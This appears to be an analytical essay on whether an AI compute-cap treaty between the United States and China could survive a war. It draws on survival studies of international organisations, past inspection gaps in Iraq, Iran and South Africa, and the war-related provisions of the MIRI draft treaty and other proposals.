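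Both studies use survival analysis, which compares how long different kinds of organisation last and counts those still alive at the end as having lasted at least that long. The result is usually a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying at any given age. A ratio of 0.5 means half the risk. (The ratios and 95% intervals below are conversions from the coefficients and standard errors in the published tables.)

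Debre and Dijkstra's full model gives a hazard ratio of 0.83 for armed conflict between members, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.96. This offers little reassurance, because the interval is compatible with conflict cutting an organisation's risk of death by almost two-thirds or nearly doubling it. The variable also includes military disputes well short of a major war, and it is measured year by year. If a war ruined an organisation but its members dissolved it later, the death could be recorded in a year of peace.

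The two studies may be compatible. Most conflicts between members are small and have little effect on the rest of the world, whereas the world wars disrupted nearly everything at once. A war between the United States and China would be more like a world war.

### Twenty staff or five hundred

Debre and Dijkstra found that the size of the secretariat had the clearest effect on survival. They divided organisations into those with more than 50 permanent staff and those with fewer, and only four of the large ones died. Three of these deaths followed what they call massive shocks. The League of Nations ended after the Second World War, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, ended with the Cold War. They attribute the end of the Rhineland Commission, which oversaw the Allied occupation of western Germany, to German rearmament. The fourth organisation, a bureau for computing policy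 that lost out to UNESCO, was a small-stakes case.

The published figures allow a rough comparison between an AI body with a staff of 20 and one with a staff of 500. A hazard ratio gives only relative risk, so the calculation needs an assumed starting risk. Suppose the body with 20 staff has a 40% chance of dying within 20 years, and so a 60% chance of surviving. Under the model, the larger body's chance of survival is 0.6 raised to the power of the hazard ratio. With a ratio of 0.23, this is about 0.89, which leaves about an 11% chance of death.

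| Period of the estimate | Hazard ratio, large against small | 95% interval | Chance that the 500-person body dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–2014 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.80 | 11% (3% to 33%) |
| 1945–2014 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 | 5% (1% to 26%) |

The 40% figure is illustrative, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty about it. Still, even the most pessimistic figure in the table favours the larger body.

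The model's result would be the same for a body of 60 employees, because it only distinguishes organisations above and below 50, so it cannot show whether the other 440 employees add anything. It also assigns each organisation one size for its whole life. If a body shrinks to a small wartime core and survives, as the International Labour Organization did, the data cannot separate the benefit of its large peacetime staff from that of the core. The core's contribution is more useful to know when planning to keep an AI secretariat dormant.

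The way Debre and Dijkstra measured size may also exaggerate its effect. They found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy in the literature, so a failed organisation with poor records could be classed as small whatever its real size. They also added six prominent organisations to their random sample, including the United Nations and NATO, and all six had survived. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-person threshold, so organisations shrinking before they failed probably does not explain much of the result.

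A more serious problem is that governments give staff to the organisations they value. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only that size and survival are related. Causation can also run the other way, as it did when the League lost staff because departing members stopped paying. If support from powerful states explains both the large staff and the long life, hiring another 480 people would not give an AI body the same protection.

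Staff can, however, help save their organisation. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other governments. Officials at the International Monetary Fund found it new work after the financial crisis of 2008. By inference, neither method would help a two-party AI body much. It would have no other members to ask for money, and if it survived by taking up different work, the compute cap might never return.

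### Whether escape clauses matter

Debre and Dijkstra also tested whether flexible treaties help organisations last, which bears on the dispute over war clauses. They recorded whether each founding treaty let members escape obligations or withdraw. In their post-1945 model with all variables included, such clauses have a hazard ratio of 1.40, with an interval from 0.50 to 3.91. They conclude that flexibility has no effect on survival, apart from a changing effect of majority voting. But the interval runs from half the risk to almost four times the risk, so it is safer to say that they could not detect an effect of escape and withdrawal clauses.

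This result supports neither critics who expect an exit clause to weaken an agreement nor drafters who expect it to help one last. Most of the treaties had some provision for withdrawal or amendment, so there were few without one to compare them with. A clause that suspends obligations only in wartime is also much narrower than a general right to leave.

### Alive but not working

An international organisation can survive and still achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations from 1948 to 2013 and classified each one year by year. She counted an organisation as dead if the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. It was a "zombie" if it still held meetings but its members traded less with each other than their size, distance and other basic features would predict, and alive if they traded at least as much as predicted. About 52%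 were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead, so a study that recorded only deaths would have missed most of the failures.

Gray modelled the odds that an organisation was in each of the three states. She expected organisations to do better if they could attract good staff, and measured how hard this was by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for living in the secretariat's city. The supplement was zero for Brussels and 50% for Freetown in Sierra Leone. One point on her relative scale, roughly the position of Georgetown in Guyana, multiplied the odds of being a zombie rather than alive by about 5.3 (interval 1.5 to 19). Organisations whose officials had real independence were also less likely to be zombies, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes no effect when both factors are in the model.

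Conflict between members was associated with zombie status but not with death. In Gray's first model, each additional military dispute in a year multiplied the odds of being a zombie by about 2.6. When the model included both staffing and independence, the figure fell to 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.4. Part of this link may come from her definition, because she counts active organisations as zombies when trade is low, and enemies trade less. But governments at war plausibly find it easier to neglect an organisation than to abolish it.

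This is not necessarily bad news for an AI agreement, because a neglected organisation can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went 18 years without a full meeting before its members met again in 2012. Under a strict ten-year rule, it could have counted as dead. A Central American organisation folded in 1973 amid conflict between El Salvador and Honduras, and re-emerged under another name in 1993. But a revival that took about 20 years would come too late to be useful for a compute cap.

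Gray also mentions that governments could create an organisation to lie dormant until they need it, and says this is more common in security than in economics. Her example is the Regional Security System in the Caribbean, founded in 1982, which has done little since the invasion of Grenada in 1983 except send troops on occasional exercises. Its members were not preparing to fight each other, so the example shows only that states will keep a mostly idle organisation in existence.

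More recent research examines decline more closely. Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2025), in *The Survival of International Organizations*, study organisations challenged by populism, the Trump presidency and emerging powers. In a policy brief of August 2026, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record and no longer treats stagnation as failure in itself. Continued meetings can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until politics changes. She also distinguishes a lack of political demand from a lack of capable staff. A war between the two main parties would be a failure of demand, which a better secretariat could not fix alone.

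### What kind of organisation an AI body would be

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that, compared with economic organisations, security organisations had a hazard ratio of 1.79 (interval 1.02 to 3.14) and technical or scientific ones 0.47 (0.25 to 0.90), if succession and merger count as survival. If they count as death, the security figure drops to 1.30 and is no longer clearly different from 1. The body in the MIRI draft would probably belong in her security category, which includes disarmament organisations, even though it would have technical staff counting chips. Giving it a technical name would not help, because she thinks technical organisations last longer partly since their work is useful and has little political importance.

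Organisations with more members also tend to last longer. Ten additional members correspond to a hazard about 27% lower. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted members at the end of each organisation's life, or in 2015 if it was still alive. As she points out, successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them, so the figure may mostly reflect earlier success. It is therefore weak grounds for inviting ten neutral states into a compute cap. Her results on open membership are harder to use, because she writes that organisations open to all states survive better, but in her regression table restricted membership lowers the risk. The variable overlaps heavily with geographical region, which may explain the conflict.

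An organisation with many members can survive the departure of a major power. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of members leaves, but they tend to survive the withdrawal of a leading regional power. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. If the United States or China left a compute cap, however, one of the two main AI developers would be unrestrained during its absence.

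None of these datasets would include an AI body whose only members were the United States and China, because they all require at least three members. The same rule excludes two-party arms control bodies such as the commission through which Washington and Moscow managed New START. Adding neutral members would bring an AI body within the definition, but the datasets would still contain few similar organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's comparison for the First World War contains two security organisations, and the large-secretariat estimate depends on four deaths. None of those four organisations limited weapons development between two hostile great powers.

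## Inspection regimes that stopped and restarted

Suppose an AI body came through a war with its staff and its chip register intact. Its inspectors would still return to data centres they had not seen for months or years, and would have to work out what had gone on there. Weapons inspectors have faced versions of this task in Iraq, Iran and South Africa. (New START offers no help, because it expired before Russia let inspectors back.)

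### One sealed store

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. If a government declares 16 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 25 kilograms, for example, an inspector weighs them, measures the enrichment with a radiation detector and compares the results with the declaration. A match shows that the declaration was right on the day of the visit. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes this accountancy as the IAEA's basic check.

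An inspector who cannot stay on site puts a numbered metal seal on each cylinder and leaves a camera that photographs the room every few minutes. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, these measures are meant to ensure that nothing changes between inspections. When the inspector returns, she compares the random scratches inside each seal, which are hard to forge, with earlier photographs of them, and reviews the camera's pictures. If nobody has touched the cylinders, her old measurements still hold, and she has continuity of knowledge. Seals and cameras would not reveal a second store that the government never declared.

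Suppose the camera fails for a week and the inspector finds four seals broken. She has to weigh everything again. If she finds all 400 kilograms at the right enrichment, the gap in monitoring has done little harm, because the same uranium cannot also be somewhere else. If she finds only 350 kilograms, she knows how much is missing but not where it went.

A gap in inspections is harder to repair at a workshop that makes centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The centrifuges made during the gap could be anywhere, and the manager's records might be the only evidence of how many were made.

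### Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear side, and a new commission called UNSCOM handled the rest. On 16 December 1998 the inspectors left Baghdad hours before American and British bombing began, and Iraq did not let them resume.

A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA, took charge in March 2000, but UNMOVIC could not inspect anything for more than two and a half years. During that time, about 60 professional staff in New York went through UNSCOM's archive, studied satellite images and drew up questions for Iraq about unresolved issues. They also trained outside experts, who went back to their ordinary jobs until UNMOVIC needed them. The Council paid for weapons inspection with 0.8%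 of Iraq's supervised oil sales. UNMOVIC hired its own staff, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed inspectors from governments and lost credibility when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq.

The preparation let inspections restart quickly. The Council demanded immediate access on 8 November 2002, and inspections began 19 days later, on 27 November. In late January Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had gone from nobody in Iraq to 260 people, about 100 of them inspectors, and that a course then under way would bring its roster to about 350. By the time the inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had made 731 inspections at 411 sites.

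The inspectors took longer to reach conclusions. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His task was easier because his inspectors had largely dismantled the programme before 1998 and had returned once a year since 2000 to check Iraq's remaining declared uranium. Blix could not say as much about chemical and biological weapons. He told the Council the same day that the main remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years.

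Iraq said, for example, that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but no inspectors had been present and Iraq had few records to show. Further visits to empty factories could not prove that the anthrax was gone.

The invasion ended the inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people who could question captured officials, reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The inspectors had returned in 19 days, but it took another 22 months and the occupation of the country to establish whether Iraq still had stockpiles.

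A roster of trained inspectors and a sorted archive would therefore shorten one part of the delay in reviving an AI agreement, at modest cost. But Iraq admitted the inspectors under pressure from an American army gathering in the region, and two undefeated AI powers would have to admit each other's inspectors without that pressure.

### Iran's sealed recordings

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and to accept cameras and inspections beyond what the ordinary rules required. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments in 2019 and dropped the last on 23 February 2021.

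*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2022) describes a compromise that kept the extra cameras running. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and the IAEA would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. It could then review the missing months and recover its continuity of knowledge.

By inference, a country at war might accept this more readily than live inspection, since its enemy would learn nothing until the fighting was over. But the recordings have to survive until then. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA did not install replacement cameras until December, and it could not be certain that nobody had made parts in the meantime. It gave up on full continuity, though it thought the surviving recordings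 would still let it check whether Iran's eventual declarations were consistent with the evidence.

The host can also end such an arrangement at any time. In June 2022, around the time the IAEA's board censured Iran over nuclear material at undeclared sites, Iran decided to remove all 27 cameras. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave the two sides three to four weeks to restore them and warned that failure would be a "fatal blow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The two sides did not restore the cameras. The Agency judged that a longer interruption would require much more stringent inspections to check Iran's declarations.

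In September the IAEA (2022) warned that it would face considerable challenges even if Iran supplied every record and the sealed recordings proved accurate. Two months later the IAEA (2022) expected that it could eventually set a new baseline, but not one that would settle what Iran had done during the gap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) treats this loss of information as permanent for centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

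### Iran after the attacks

Enriched uranium was better monitored until June 2025, because Iran still admitted inspectors under an older safeguards agreement, in force since 1974. They visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the new plant on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

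By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA holds in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran replied in February 2026 that continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

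Inspectors regained some access within months. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures. According to an account quoted in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Iran would also report on the attacked facilities and the nuclear material there. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the attacked ones. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, 72 days after signing it.

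Satellites could only partly replace the inspectors. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that the site had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

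In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. Since the second round of attacks, it had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. It could not establish where the enriched uranium was, how many centrifuges Iran had or whether enrichment had stopped. Grossi wrote that he could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described him as "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan, which his inspectors had never seen and whose exact location they did not know.

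The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the other 8 from how the plants had been running. The Agency's guidelines call for a check on such material every month. After 17 months without one, nobody outside Iran could say whether any of the uranium still existed.

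The IAEA had 122 inspectors designated for Iran in September 2025 and was ready to resume at short notice a year later, so a shortage of inspectors does not explain the delay. Iran has promised to resume full inspections once conditions permit (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). But its deputy foreign minister first wanted a permanent end to the war and Iran's demands met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. On 19 November, the United States and three European powers accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Even counting only from April, when the heaviest fighting had wound down, the delay had by then reached seven months.

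Iran also had reason to distrust the inspectors themselves. The Business Times notes that both rounds of attacks followed critical IAEA findings, and Iran accused the attackers of using the Agency's legal authority as cover. It also feared that an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. An inspector asking to enter a bombed data centre during a truce would meet the same suspicion, even if she only wanted to count the chips. Grossi proposed gradual steps, which seems sensible, and undamaged sites are an obvious place to start.

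### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. IAEA inspectors began work that November, but President de Klerk did not disclose the weapons programme until March 1993. Nobody had monitored the programme, so the inspectors had no earlier monitoring record to build on and had to reconstruct years of production from what the government had kept.

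Most of the work concerned a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which had closed in 1990. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small amount richer in uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and a large amount of leftovers poorer in it. The uranium-235 that went in has to equal what came out. South Africa gave the plant's operating records to the inspectors, who used them to compare the uranium-235 in the feed with the total in the product and leftovers.

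In 1992 the uranium accounts did not quite balance. After further work, the IAEA judged in September 1993 that the amounts South Africa had declared were consistent with what the plant could have produced. That judgment leaves some room for error because there was so much leftover uranium to measure. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the enrichment of 250 tonnes of leftover uranium amounts to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

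South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons documents, but it had kept accounts of the enriched uranium it recovered from the bombs. It also wanted to convince the world that it had disarmed, so it let inspectors visit former weapons sites and question the people who had worked there. Even so, the IAEA did not conclude until about 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, which is the broadest assurance the agency gives.

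### Which losses records can repair

| Case | Monitoring stopped | Inspectors returned | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | December 1998 | November 2002 | No sign of a revived nuclear programme by March 2003, but chemical and biological questions still open |
| Iran, centrifuge production | February 2021, with sealed recordings until June 2022 | Not by November 2026 | Past production permanently uncertain |
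| Iran, enriched uranium | June 2025 | Not to the bombed sites by November 2026 | No current figure for the stockpile |
| South Africa | No earlier monitoring of the weapons programme | November 1991 | Declared production consistent with the records by September 1993 |

South Africa's operating records were useful because inspectors could check them against tonnes of uranium that still existed. Anyone who understated the output of enriched uranium would also have had to falsify the feed records or explain why the leftover uranium did not match. Iraq had little evidence to support its account of the anthrax, so it might have been unable to prove that account even if it was entirely true.

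Inspectors could still regain most of their lost knowledge of Iran's uranium stock if Iran opened the tunnels and they found about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. They would still have to ask whether Iran had secretly enriched more, and they might never get an exact total if bombs had buried or scattered some of it. Centrifuges would be harder to verify, because even if Iran handed over complete production logs, the IAEA would have no equally good way to show that the workshop had not made another thousand.

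Records are therefore better evidence that a government's declaration is correct than that it is complete. Their usefulness also depends on the government wanting inspectors to believe it. South Africa's government wanted this, but one that has just fought a war against the other party might prefer to leave its strength somewhat uncertain.

### Chips

AI chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because they are the machines that make the dangerous product. After a war, inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and compare the total with prewar stocks plus wartime production, minus losses. They would have an advantage that inspectors lacked in Iran, which made its own centrifuge parts. Some of the few companies that make advanced chips are in countries that might stay neutral, which would keep their sales records out of the belligerents' reach. This advantage would shrink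 if the war led each side to build its own factories or destroyed the factories that held the records.

Chips also lose value with age, unlike uranium. Uranium-235 hidden in 2025 will still be as useful for a bomb in 2045, but a chip of the same age will be slow and may not work at all. Ageing would therefore make a few thousand chips that inspectors missed matter less each year. But better training methods would let the same chips train more capable models, and over a war of two or three years that gain could easily outweigh the loss from ageing.

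Establishing what the chips did is harder. An enrichment plant leaves depleted uranium and traces of dust that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but a chip that spent the war on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that spent it forecasting the weather. Inspectors could multiply the number of chips by the length of the war to get the most computation they could have performed, then ask the operator to account for it with job logs and electricity bills. This follows the South African method, but without physical residue to check the records against. A log that falsely recorded a training run as weather forecasting would still match the electricity bill.

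Saved copies of a model from different points in its training could provide some of the missing verification. An inspector could take two successive copies and the data used between them, repeat that stretch of training and see whether the first copy turned into the second. Faking a convincing training history would be difficult without doing much of the training. But the test would confirm only the runs that the operator had chosen to disclose. To rule out others, the inspector would also need to know that the disclosed runs accounted for all of the chips' computing time, and a wartime government would probably have classified much of what its computers were doing.

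### Model weights

Inspectors returning after a gap can recount cylinders of uranium to see whether any are missing, but they cannot check a model's weights this way because copying them leaves the original intact. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. An inspector who watched an official delete that file from a government server would know that one copy was gone, but not how many others remained.

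Finding all 400 kilograms in the storeroom showed that no declared uranium had gone elsewhere, but finding a model's file does not rule out other copies. Seals and cameras could help if they covered the computer from the start of training and it had no connection to any outside network. But a single unwatched hour would be enough to copy the weights, and no later inspection could undo that. Even sealed recordings like those used in Iran would have to be complete, because the copying could have happened during any missing hour.

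A copy of a model on a disk can do nothing until someone runs it, so inspectors could look for the chips instead. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unregistered, and sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold DeepSeek-V3. Running thousands of copies at once would take a large data centre, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding, but a small group could run one copy in an office.

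If a two-year war interrupted inspections under an AI agreement, returning inspectors could therefore establish a reasonable count of chips and, with luck, a partial account of what the chips had computed, but they could not confirm that a model trained during the war no longer existed. Each side would have to assume that the other still had every model it had trained, and perhaps some that its spies had stolen.

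## What current and proposed AI agreements say about war

None of the MIRI draft's 15 articles, which cover subjects from chip factories to whistleblower protection, deals with a war between the parties. The draft has no procedure for suspension and no exemption for defence. Article XII permits military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence, so the draft allows for fighting over enforcement, but it does not set out how fighting would affect the agreement.

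### The MIRI draft during a war

If the United States and China went to war while the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues was in force, several of its rules would become stricter. Medium-sized training runs need approval from both countries' inspectors, so no American company could lawfully start one after the Chinese inspectors left. AI chip factories must stop production if nobody can monitor them. If the technical body decides that it can no longer verify what a data centre's AI chips are doing, the owner must power off the chips.

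These rules make sense in peacetime because they stop a government from gaining anything by obstructing inspectors. In wartime they would require both sides to give up AI when they most wanted it. Each power can veto the technical body's decisions, so an order to power off would probably never take effect. But governments would still need written approval for training, and one that kept training without it would be in breach. Its enemy could cite that breach after the war as a reason not to return to the treaty.

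The closest provision to a defence exemption lets the technical body use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they insist on some way to check that no dangerous work is happening there. The technical body can also authorise larger training runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Either power could veto such an exception, so a country at war would need its enemy's consent to use one for a military model.

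The treaty's rule on moving AI chips would work rather well in a war. A party must normally give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, but in an emergency it can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. A government could therefore take its chips out of missile range without breaking the treaty, and the technical body would have to confirm the move afterwards.

The chip register is a problem because each belligerent would already hold a recent list of the other's AI data centres when war began. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so neither would need to capture the secretariat to get the list. The draft also gathers chips into fewer sites, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that these are easier to disable.

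An Executive Council consisting of the United States and China appoints the technical body's director, funds the body and takes all positive decisions by consensus. A war between them would stop both the funding and the appointments, so the body would soon struggle to operate. The director could still change the compute thresholds in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. The council's two members can amend the agreement without asking the other parties. If both wanted to restore a modified cap, they could therefore do so in a single joint decision, although their own legislatures might want a say.

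*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a different version. Its council has 15 member states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions need only a majority. Ten members make a quorum, so the council could keep meeting without the United States and China if the other members stayed out of the war. All parties fund the agency on a scale derived from the UN budget, of which the two countries pay about 42%. Losing their contributions would strain the agency but would not immediately close it.

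The website version also withholds information about declared training runs from other governments unless the agency finds a violation. Its approval rule is riskier, because a proposed run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can ask for more time, but if it had lost most of its staff to a war, it might fail to do even that, and training runs would then be approved by default.

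### Leaving under Article XV

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, so unlike the 1936 naval treaty, it could not expire during a war. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. A war over Taiwan might not meet that test, since its main cause would be a territorial dispute, though a lawyer could argue that Taiwan's chip factories make the war related to the agreement's subject matter.

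Withdrawal takes 12 months, during which the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable. The Executive Council must approve whoever takes control of the exported equipment, so in a war between the council's two members, the departing state would need its enemy's approval. The website's version of *Article XV* gives that role to the international agency, which would be less humiliating for the departing state but would not make the transfer more likely.

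Neither version provides for suspension, so a government at war would probably break the treaty rather than keep to the cap or dismantle its data centres.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal. The two powers could install kill switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or fit new chips with locks that disable them unless several parties keep renewing their approval. These devices might enforce the cap in wartime better than any legal duty. But they would also be weapons, and each side would have a reason to use its switch on the first day of a war. A government that expected war might disable the switches in advance, breaking the agreement before any fighting began. Scher and colleagues also mention keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries, where the host could confiscate it. If the host stayed neutral, this arrangement would be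 more likely to survive.

### If an Article XII strike starts the war

If American intelligence found what looked like a training run far above the cap at a Chinese facility, the United States would not have to prove China's purpose, because Article II presumes that unauthorised work above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The United States should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, unless time was short. It could then sabotage the facility through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the building, if the action was necessary and proportionate.

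The United States would also have to publish a statement giving the strike's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. China would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a strike that met the article's requirements. If it retaliated anyway, each side would claim that the other had broken the treaty. China could deny that the run existed, or argue that cutting off the building's power would have been enough.

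Nobody could settle that dispute. The Executive Council reviews every strike, but it acts by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself. The 2011 articles on armed conflict bar an aggressor from suspending a treaty to its own advantage, but the draft provides that a proper strike is not aggression, so applying that rule would again depend on whether the strike was proper. The UN Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, so agreeing to Article XII could not make an unlawful attack lawful.

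Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Writing the rule down makes deterrence clearer and adds limits, such as a ban on annexing territory. The argument is reasonable, and a credible threat of force might prevent a violation that would otherwise destroy the agreement.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 attacks on Iran as precedents, but these are less encouraging for revival because both led to long breaks in inspection. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work. Under their draft, a strike ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when someone verifies that the equipment has been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides that the threat has ceased.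 The first two would normally require inspectors, whom the target would probably have expelled, so in practice the attacker would decide.

The published conditions could still be useful, because many wars begin without a clear statement of what would end them, and here the United States would have promised to stop if China met the conditions. But a larger war would probably acquire other aims. Afterwards, the Chinese government would have to readmit inspectors under a treaty that the United States had used to justify bombing China. This would presumably be harder than reviving the same treaty after a war about something else.

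### Finke's four months

Lennart Finke's 2026 survey, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements should end. He assumes the NATO countries and China have accepted a limit on training compute. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

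Finke based the four-month figure on how long data centres take to build. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but builders had completed one frontier facility in about four, so he chose four. Four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke adds that the figure assumes construction does not get faster.

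Finke keeps the notice period for withdrawal short so that a departing state can resume AI development in time to compete, whereas the MIRI draft makes it long so that the other parties can remove the departing state's capacity to build dangerous AI. Neither period was designed for a war between signatories. A government that saw war coming six months ahead could lawfully leave Finke's agreement before the fighting began, but not MIRI's.

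The five-year term would also be awkward if it ended during a war. For example, the agreement would expire halfway through a two-year war that began at the end of its fourth year, unless the enemies agreed to extend it. Finke notes that the nuclear ban treaty keeps a party bound until an armed conflict ends, but his recommendation has no similar rule.

War would also weaken the main reason to comply. Finke assumes that the parties cannot shut down each other's AI projects, so they comply mostly to protect their reputations, which are especially valuable if they expect to keep trading. Two countries that are bombing each other have little mutual trade left to protect, though they might still care what neutral countries think.

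Finke describes the Washington Naval Treaty's termination article but omits its war clause, and his dates conflict. He gives a minimum term of about 14 years, then puts Japan's notice of termination at the end of a 24-year period. Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than 13 years after the signing. These corrections affect his argument a little. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. But under that treaty a party could suspend most of its duties in wartime, and Japan could end it for everyone, so it is weak evidence for an agreement without exits.

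### National institutes or a joint project

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and examine any model above it during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

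National institutes have an advantage in a war because each government pays its own staff and keeps its own records. An American institute could continue testing American models after every Chinese official had left Washington. But it would answer to a government at war, which could order it to approve a useful but dangerous model, and Beijing could not check whether it had done so. The Observatory suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, though that institution would still have to survive the war.

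Other proposals include an international research institute that could exceed the limits that bind everyone else. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a proposed joint development project meant to replace a race between countries. Finke thinks such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member. This suggests that holding all the most capable models in one place would be especially dangerous during a war. If the project were in one of the warring countries, that government could seize the models, and the other side might bomb the building to prevent it. A neutral site would help, but staff from both countries could still take copies home.

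The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), written by its head, endorses a looser proposal, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. States would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. Such a compact would be easier to keep during a war because it would demand less of states, but it would also restrain them less.

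### What already exists

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on training compute. Article 3 excludes national defence, so the convention needs no war clause to exempt armed forces. A party can withdraw with about three months' notice. The Council's permanent secretariat in Strasbourg serves the convention, and parties report to a conference on what they have done. The United States helped negotiate the text, but China did not.

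The network of national AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The network lets technical staff compare testing methods and imposes no obligations that a war could suspend.

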